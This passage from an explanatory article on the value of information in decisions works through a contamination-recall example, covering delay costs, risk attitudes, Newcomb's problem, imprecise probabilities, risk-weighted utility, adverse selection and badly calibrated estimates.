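The figure of 1,250 is too high if the firm would learn the rate anyway. For the firm that found four contaminated batches in eight, knowing the exact rate is worth 2.35 per batch. If it always finds out afterwards whether a batch was contaminated, then after 20 more batches it will have free information worth 1.45 per batch. Knowing the exact rate would then add only about 0.90 per batch, and this amount keeps falling with further batches. A study of the rate is therefore worth most at the start, or to a firm that seldom finds out whether its batches were contaminated.

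Whitmeyer (2024) proves in *Making Information More Valuable* that repeating a decision raises the value of any information about it, even if the chooser gives later payoffs less weight.

### A third action

Bickel cites a 1981 proof by Hilton that having more options does not always make information more valuable, and the recall problem shows why.

Suppose the firm can also heat-treat the batch, which costs 20 if the batch is clean and 45 if it is contaminated. At a 0.50 probability of contamination, heat treatment costs 32.5 on average, so the firm prefers it to a recall. Heat treatment is the best action at any probability from about 0.27 to 0.80.

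Suppose that instead of heat treatment, the firm can recall the batch and sue the supplier. If the batch is contaminated, the firm wins and the total cost is 20. If the batch is clean, the firm loses and pays 100. Suing is best only when the probability of contamination is above 0.75.

| Information, starting from 0.50 | Recall or ship only | With heat treatment | With a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
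| Study that ends at 0.30 or 0.70 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 80% kit | 10 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Perfect test | 20 | 12.5 | 30 |

Having heat treatment as an option makes the firm better off. It lowers the value of the kit at some starting probabilities and raises it at others. At a starting probability of 0.80, for example, the kit is worth nothing to a firm that can only recall or ship. If the firm can also heat-treat the batch, the kit is worth 2.4, because a clear result lowers the probability to 0.50 and the firm switches to treatment.

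Whitmeyer works out when adding an action never lowers the value of any information, whatever the starting probability. The new action must be the best choice at some probabilities, and the same existing action must have been best at all of them. The lawsuit meets this condition because it replaces only a plain recall. Heat treatment replaces recalling at some probabilities and shipping at others, so it fails.

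His own example is a doctor treating an injured hand, which may have a sprain, a simple break or a displaced break. At first the doctor can only put on a cast or do nothing. If the doctor considers the two equally good, any information helps. Adding the option of a course of exercises, which is tolerable for either a sprain or a break, makes weak information worthless to this doctor. Adding the option of surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident of a displaced break, never makes information less valuable.

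De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, shows that all information is at least as valuable for one decision as for another exactly when the first decision is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision about the same states, with the payoffs added together. The lawsuit fits this description because the firm decides whether to sue separately from what to do with the batch. Suing gains 20 if the batch is contaminated and loses 60 if it is clean. Heat treatment is not a separate decision, because choosing it means neither recalling nor shipping.

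The proof uses the graph of the best payoff at each probability. If information is always worth more in one problem than in another, subtracting the second problem's graph from the first's leaves a convex curve. Any convex curve is the best-payoff graph of some decision, and adding that decision to the second problem gives the first problem's graph.

### The cost of waiting

Information often has a cost even if nobody charges for it, because acting later can be more expensive. Suppose the study that ends at 0.30 or 0.70 takes a week, and by then a recall will cost 46 instead of 40. Half the time the firm ships at an average cost of 30, and half the time it recalls for 46. The average is 38, so waiting is worth 2 instead of 5. If a recall would cost 50 next week, waiting is worth nothing.

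The rise in price matters only if the firm ends up recalling, so the firm should count half of it. The firm should count the full cost of a week's storage, because it pays that whatever the study finds.

Anyone who uses weather forecasts has this problem, since a better forecast is usually on its way. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost-loss rule to cover it. The decision to wait then depends on two probabilities of probabilities, so the user needs to know how the next forecast might differ from this one, as well as how likely bad weather is now. In tests on temperature forecasts, the method led to better decisions than three simpler rules.

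Delay can be much more harmful in conservation. In *Beyond expected values*, Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues (2023) point out that putting off action can damage ecosystems or cause extinctions, which is a reason to act promptly when perfect information would be worth little.

### Attitudes to risk

In Bickel's oil example, learning the well's true value is worth $3.96 million to a company that cares only about average payoffs and $4.90 million to a company with a risk tolerance of $100 million. Both companies would drill without the information. The second company is more cautious and minds the possible losses more, so it will pay more to avoid drilling a bad well.

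Caution can also lower the value. Bickel cites Mehrez's 1985 proof that if the risky option's average payoff is no better than the safe option's, a cautious chooser will never pay more for perfect information than one who cares only about averages. This applies to the firm at 0.50, because shipping is risky and costs more on average than a recall.

The table gives the most the firm should pay for a perfect test. The cautious firm has the same type of utility function as Bickel's company, with a risk tolerance of 100.

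| Present probability | Choice without the test | Cares only about averages | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Ship | 12 | 20.2 |
| 0.50 | Recall | 20 | 18.0 |

When the probability of contamination is 0.20, the test protects the firm from shipping a contaminated batch and losing 100. At 0.50, the firm would recall the batch even without the test, so it already avoids that loss. Buying the test would replace a certain loss of 40 with a gamble in which the firm pays for the test and may still have to recall the batch. Hilton's paper also proved that no general rule links caution to the value of information.

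Some people are averse to refining a probability and finding that it made no difference. Akinlotan and colleagues suggest reporting the chance of this alongside the average value. One of their examples is a disease test at a site where managers might release frogs. A negative result changes the plan and adds about 17 frogs to the expected population. There is a 40% chance that the test changes nothing, so it adds about 10 frogs on average.

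They say the 40% might put off a cautious manager. But a manager who wants as many frogs as possible should compare the average of 10 with the cost of the test plus any frogs lost through delay. A test that changes nothing 40% of the time is still quite useful. The study that ends at 0.30 or 0.70 changes nothing half the time and is worth 5.

### A spread that is too narrow

With a spread of 0.10, the normal formula puts the value of refining the firm's probability at 0.83. If the true spread is 0.20, the flip point is only half a spread away, and the value is

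100 × 0.20 × (0.3521 − 0.5 × 0.3085) = 3.96.

Doubling the spread made the value almost five times as large. An overconfident firm could easily underestimate the spread, because people who are too sure of their present estimate will also expect new work to change it little.

A firm that is unsure of the spread should average the study's value over the possible spreads. Suppose the present probability is 0.70, and the spread is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.20. The study is worth about $4 in the first case and $586 in the second, or $295 on average. Using the average spread of 0.15 would give only $127. Most of the $295 comes from the possibility that the spread is 0.20, in which case the firm could learn much more than the average spread suggests.

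The firm can judge the likely spread by how far similar studies moved its estimates in the past. It shouldn't assume a large spread just because someone wants a study.

### When the payoffs are uncertain too

The firm may also be unsure what a contaminated shipment would cost. Suppose the loss is equally likely to be 60 or 140, which still averages 100. If the firm learns that the loss is 60, shipping costs 30 on average, so it ships and saves 10. If it learns that the loss is 140, it recalls as planned. Learning the loss is therefore worth 5, the same as the study that moves the probability to 0.30 or 0.70.

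Doing both is worth only 5.5, assuming the two findings are independent. The firm would ship only if the probability fell to 0.30 and the loss turned out to be 60. This has a one-in-four chance of happening and would save 22. In the other three cases, shipping costs at least 42.

Two pieces of information can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose the loss is 80 or 120, and studying the cleaning logs can move the probability to 0.45 or 0.55. Finding out the loss is worth nothing alone, and neither is studying the logs. But if the probability is 0.45 and the loss is 80, shipping costs 36 and saves 4, so doing both is worth 1. Bickel cites a 1989 paper by Samson and colleagues for the general point that values of information don't simply add up.

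Poh and Horvitz calculate the value of refining payoffs for their party host. There is a 0.4 chance of rain, and an outdoor party is worth 0.60 on average. The host thinks that after careful reflection he would value an indoor party between 0.62 and 0.72 in rain, and between 0.52 and 0.62 in sunshine, with all values in each range equally likely. The average payoff indoors is 0.61, so he plans to hold the party indoors. He would move it outdoors only if reflection lowered the indoor average below 0.60.

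The average payoff indoors gives the payoff in rain a weight of 0.4 and the payoff in sunshine a weight of 0.6. Each payoff has a range 0.10 wide, so the weighted ranges are 0.04 and 0.06 wide, and the average can be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.66. Its probability density rises in a straight line between 0.56 and 0.60, stays level at 1/0.06 until 0.62, and then falls to zero at 0.66.

The part below 0.60 is a triangle with a base of 0.04, so its area is ½ × 0.04 × (1/0.06) = 1/3. This is the chance that he moves the party outdoors. The average distance below 0.60 within the triangle is a third of its base, or 0.0133. Therefore

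value = 1/3 × 0.0133 = 0.0044.

Poh and Horvitz report a value of 0.02733. They approximate the whole density as a triangle with its peak at 0.61, which is reasonable and should give 0.0043. But between 0.60 and 0.61, where the density is still rising, their integral uses the formula for the falling side, so the probabilities add up to 1.04 instead of 1.

Refining the payoffs is worth about a fifth as much as refining the probability of rain, so the host should think about the weather first. The slip reverses that order, because the printed value of refining the probability is only 0.0224.

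### Why free information can't lower the expected payoff

The values so far have been negative only where the firm had to pay for the information or followed a test that it should have ignored. A short proof shows that this must be so. Pettigrew credits the proof to Hosiasson's 1931 paper rather than Good's later one.

Let V(q) be the best expected payoff available at probability q, and let L(q) be the expected payoff of the action that is best now, at probability p. In the recall problem, that action is recalling, and L(q) is −40 at every q. Then

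mean of V(Q) ≥ mean of L(Q) = L(p) = V(p).

The first step holds because V, the best payoff at each probability, is never below L. The second holds because L is a straight line and the mean of Q is p. The third holds by the definition of L. The left side is the expected payoff with refinement and the right side is the expected payoff without it, so refinement can't have a negative value. Its value is positive if there is any chance that the present choice will stop being the best.

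The firm could always ignore what it learns and recall the batch anyway, so it does something else only if it expects to do better. Hosiasson proved a stronger result, that more informative evidence is always worth at least as much as less informative evidence when both are free.

Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the proof covers any change of belief in which the expected new probability equals the present one, even if nobody can put the evidence into words. The proof doesn't depend on tests or observations, so it also applies when the firm only thinks harder about what it already knows.

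Skyrms also lists the proof's assumptions. Gathering the information must not change the state. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The chooser must also be certain of revising the probability correctly and then choosing the best action. Someone who learned the truth and deliberately chose the worst action would be better off not learning it.

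### Choices that influence the state

An action that changes the state doesn't by itself make information harmful. Suppose there is a 0.20 chance that the batch is contaminated now, and a journey in warm lorries would contaminate a clean batch 30% of the time. Shipping costs 44 on average and recalling costs 40, so the firm recalls. If it could first learn the batch's present condition, it would recall a contaminated batch and ship a clean one at an average cost of 30. Its expected cost would fall from 40 to 32. The proof still works, as long as the states describe what is already settled when the firm chooses.

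The harder case is an action that is evidence about the state but doesn't affect it. In Newcomb's problem, a psychological test has predicted whether you will take only an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the test predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. In evidential decision theory, the value of an action is its expected payoff given that you choose it. If the test is right 90% of the time, taking one box is worth $900,000 on this theory and taking both is worth $101,000.

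Now the experimenter offers you a free look inside the opaque box. Whatever you see, taking both boxes will then get you $1,000 more, so you know you will take both. People who take both usually find the opaque box empty. Skyrms concludes that a follower of evidential decision theory would presumably refuse to look. With these numbers, they should even be willing to pay a large sum to avoid looking.

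The main reply is that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and looking can't change that. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, recommends taking both boxes whether or not you look, so looking is worth nothing but does no harm. Pettigrew describes a 2024 proof by Michael Nielsen that, among theories that judge an action by supposing you perform it, only certain causal theories never give free information a negative value. People who are sure that taking one box is right will see this as a limit on the theorem, while others will see it as another reason to reject evidential decision theory.

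### Imprecise probabilities

A chooser who has a set of probabilities instead of a single one may follow the rule of picking the action whose worst expected payoff across the set is highest. Under this rule, a free and truthful answer can leave the chooser worse off.

Suppose the firm is sure that the right probability for its own batch is 0.30, so it plans to ship at an average cost of 30. A second batch comes from a factory the firm knows nothing about, so the firm allows every probability from 0 to 1 for that batch. Someone offers to tell the firm whether the two batches are in the same state.

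Whether the batches are alike or different, the probability for the firm's own batch now depends on the unknown probability for the other, and could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case for shipping is now a loss of 100, so the firm recalls the batch at a cost of 40 and is 10 worse off than it was without the answer.

This kind of widening is called dilation. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that people who use sets of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what they want to predict.

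Steele and Bradley (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, try to keep imprecise beliefs without this result. They prefer decision rules that permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to avoid it. For example, a rule might allow any action that is best at some probability in the set. The firm could then ship after either answer, as it had planned. This only partly solves the problem, because the rule would also allow the firm to recall the batch.

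### Risk-weighted utility

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory gives bad outcomes extra weight in a way that ordinary utilities can't. It values an option by starting with its worst payoff and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. In an example from *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye uses a function that squares the chance, so a chance of 1/2 counts as 1/4.

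| State | Chance | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The first lottery scores (1/2)² + (1/6)² = 0.28. The second scores −1 + (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² = 0.14, so the chooser takes the first. Suppose they can find out for free whether state 3 holds. If it does, both lotteries pay nothing. If it doesn't, the chances of states 1 and 2 become 1/3 and 2/3. The first lottery now scores 1.11 and the second 1.22, so the chooser would switch to the second.

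Finding out therefore leads to the same payoffs as choosing the second lottery from the start, which the chooser currently values at only 0.14. A chooser who foresees this will refuse the information.

Ye replies that the trouble comes from abandoning a plan. Free evidence only adds to the plans someone can follow, and they can still choose "take the first lottery whatever I learn". People who are certain to stick to the plan that looked best beforehand never lose by getting more evidence. This holds for most of the rival decision theories, including many that use sets of probabilities. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should stick to such a plan after coming to prefer something else, and Ye doesn't try to settle that question.

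### How other people react

Information can also hurt you when other people know that you have it. Suppose several competing traders are willing to take over the firm's batch, and all its risks, for a fee. A trader loses 50 on a contaminated batch and makes 20 on a clean one. At a probability of 0.50, the trader loses 15 on average, so competition brings the fee down to 15. The firm would rather pay that than recall the batch for 40.

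Then the firm gets a free, perfect test, and the traders hear about it. The firm would ship a clean batch at no cost rather than pay a fee, so the traders assume that any batch it offers them is contaminated and ask for 50. The firm now ships a clean batch and recalls a contaminated one, at an average cost of 20.

| What the firm and the traders know | Firm's expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the batch | 15 |
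| Traders know that the firm has tested but can't see the result | 20 |
| The firm has tested in secret | 7.5 |
| The firm can prove the result | 10 |

This is a version of George Akerlof's argument about used cars, where buyers are wary because sellers know more than they do. Testing in secret would save the firm 7.5, but the traders' reaction costs it money. The proof excludes that reaction by holding everything fixed except the firm's own probability and choice. The firm should count the reaction as a cost of testing, or find a way to prove its results.

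### Trusting a badly calibrated estimate

A much more common way to lose money is to trust an estimate that is more extreme than the evidence supports. Suppose an analyst's study will put the probability of contamination at either 0.30 or 0.70, and the firm expects to gain 5 from the study. But the analyst overreacts to evidence. Batches are contaminated 45% of the time when the analyst reports 0.30, and 55% of the time when the analyst reports 0.70.

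After a report of 0.30, the firm ships at an average cost of 45 instead of recalling for 40. This happens half the time, so the firm loses 2.5 on average by using the study, even if the study is free.

An overrated test kit has the same effect. If the firm starts at 0.50 and always follows the kit, the kit is worth 50a − 30, where a is its true accuracy. At 80% accuracy it is worth 10, as before. At 60% it is worth nothing, and at 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, its value is −5.

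A firm that knows about the problem can correct for it. It would read the analyst's 0.30 as 0.45 and recall the batch anyway, so the study would be useless but harmless. To make the correction, the firm needs records of the analyst's past probabilities and what happened in each case.

It's harder when the mistake is in the firm's own reasoning. Pettigrew has an example in which every answer is true. A handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If it is rose or teal, its owner will tell you "rose or teal", and if it is ochre, "teal or ochre". You can take a bet that wins 3 if it is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before you hear the answer, you refuse the bet because it loses a third of a unit on average. If you then simply rule out the colour the owner didn't name, the probability of teal becomes 1/2 after either answer and the bet looks worth taking, so you will always take a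 bet that you already know loses on average.

The probability of teal is 1/3 now and will be 1/2 whatever you hear. That is a warning sign, because the mean of the later probability should equal the present one. The calculation leaves out how the owner chooses the answer. Once you take that into account, "teal or ochre" means that the handkerchief is ochre.

Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that it can be rational to turn down free and relevant information, because people have good reasons to doubt that they will revise their beliefs correctly. Suppose the firm does the study itself and thinks there is some chance, x, that it will overreact as badly as the analyst did. The study is then worth 5(1 − x) − 2.5x, which is negative when x is above two-thirds. In that case, the firm should recall the batch without doing the study.
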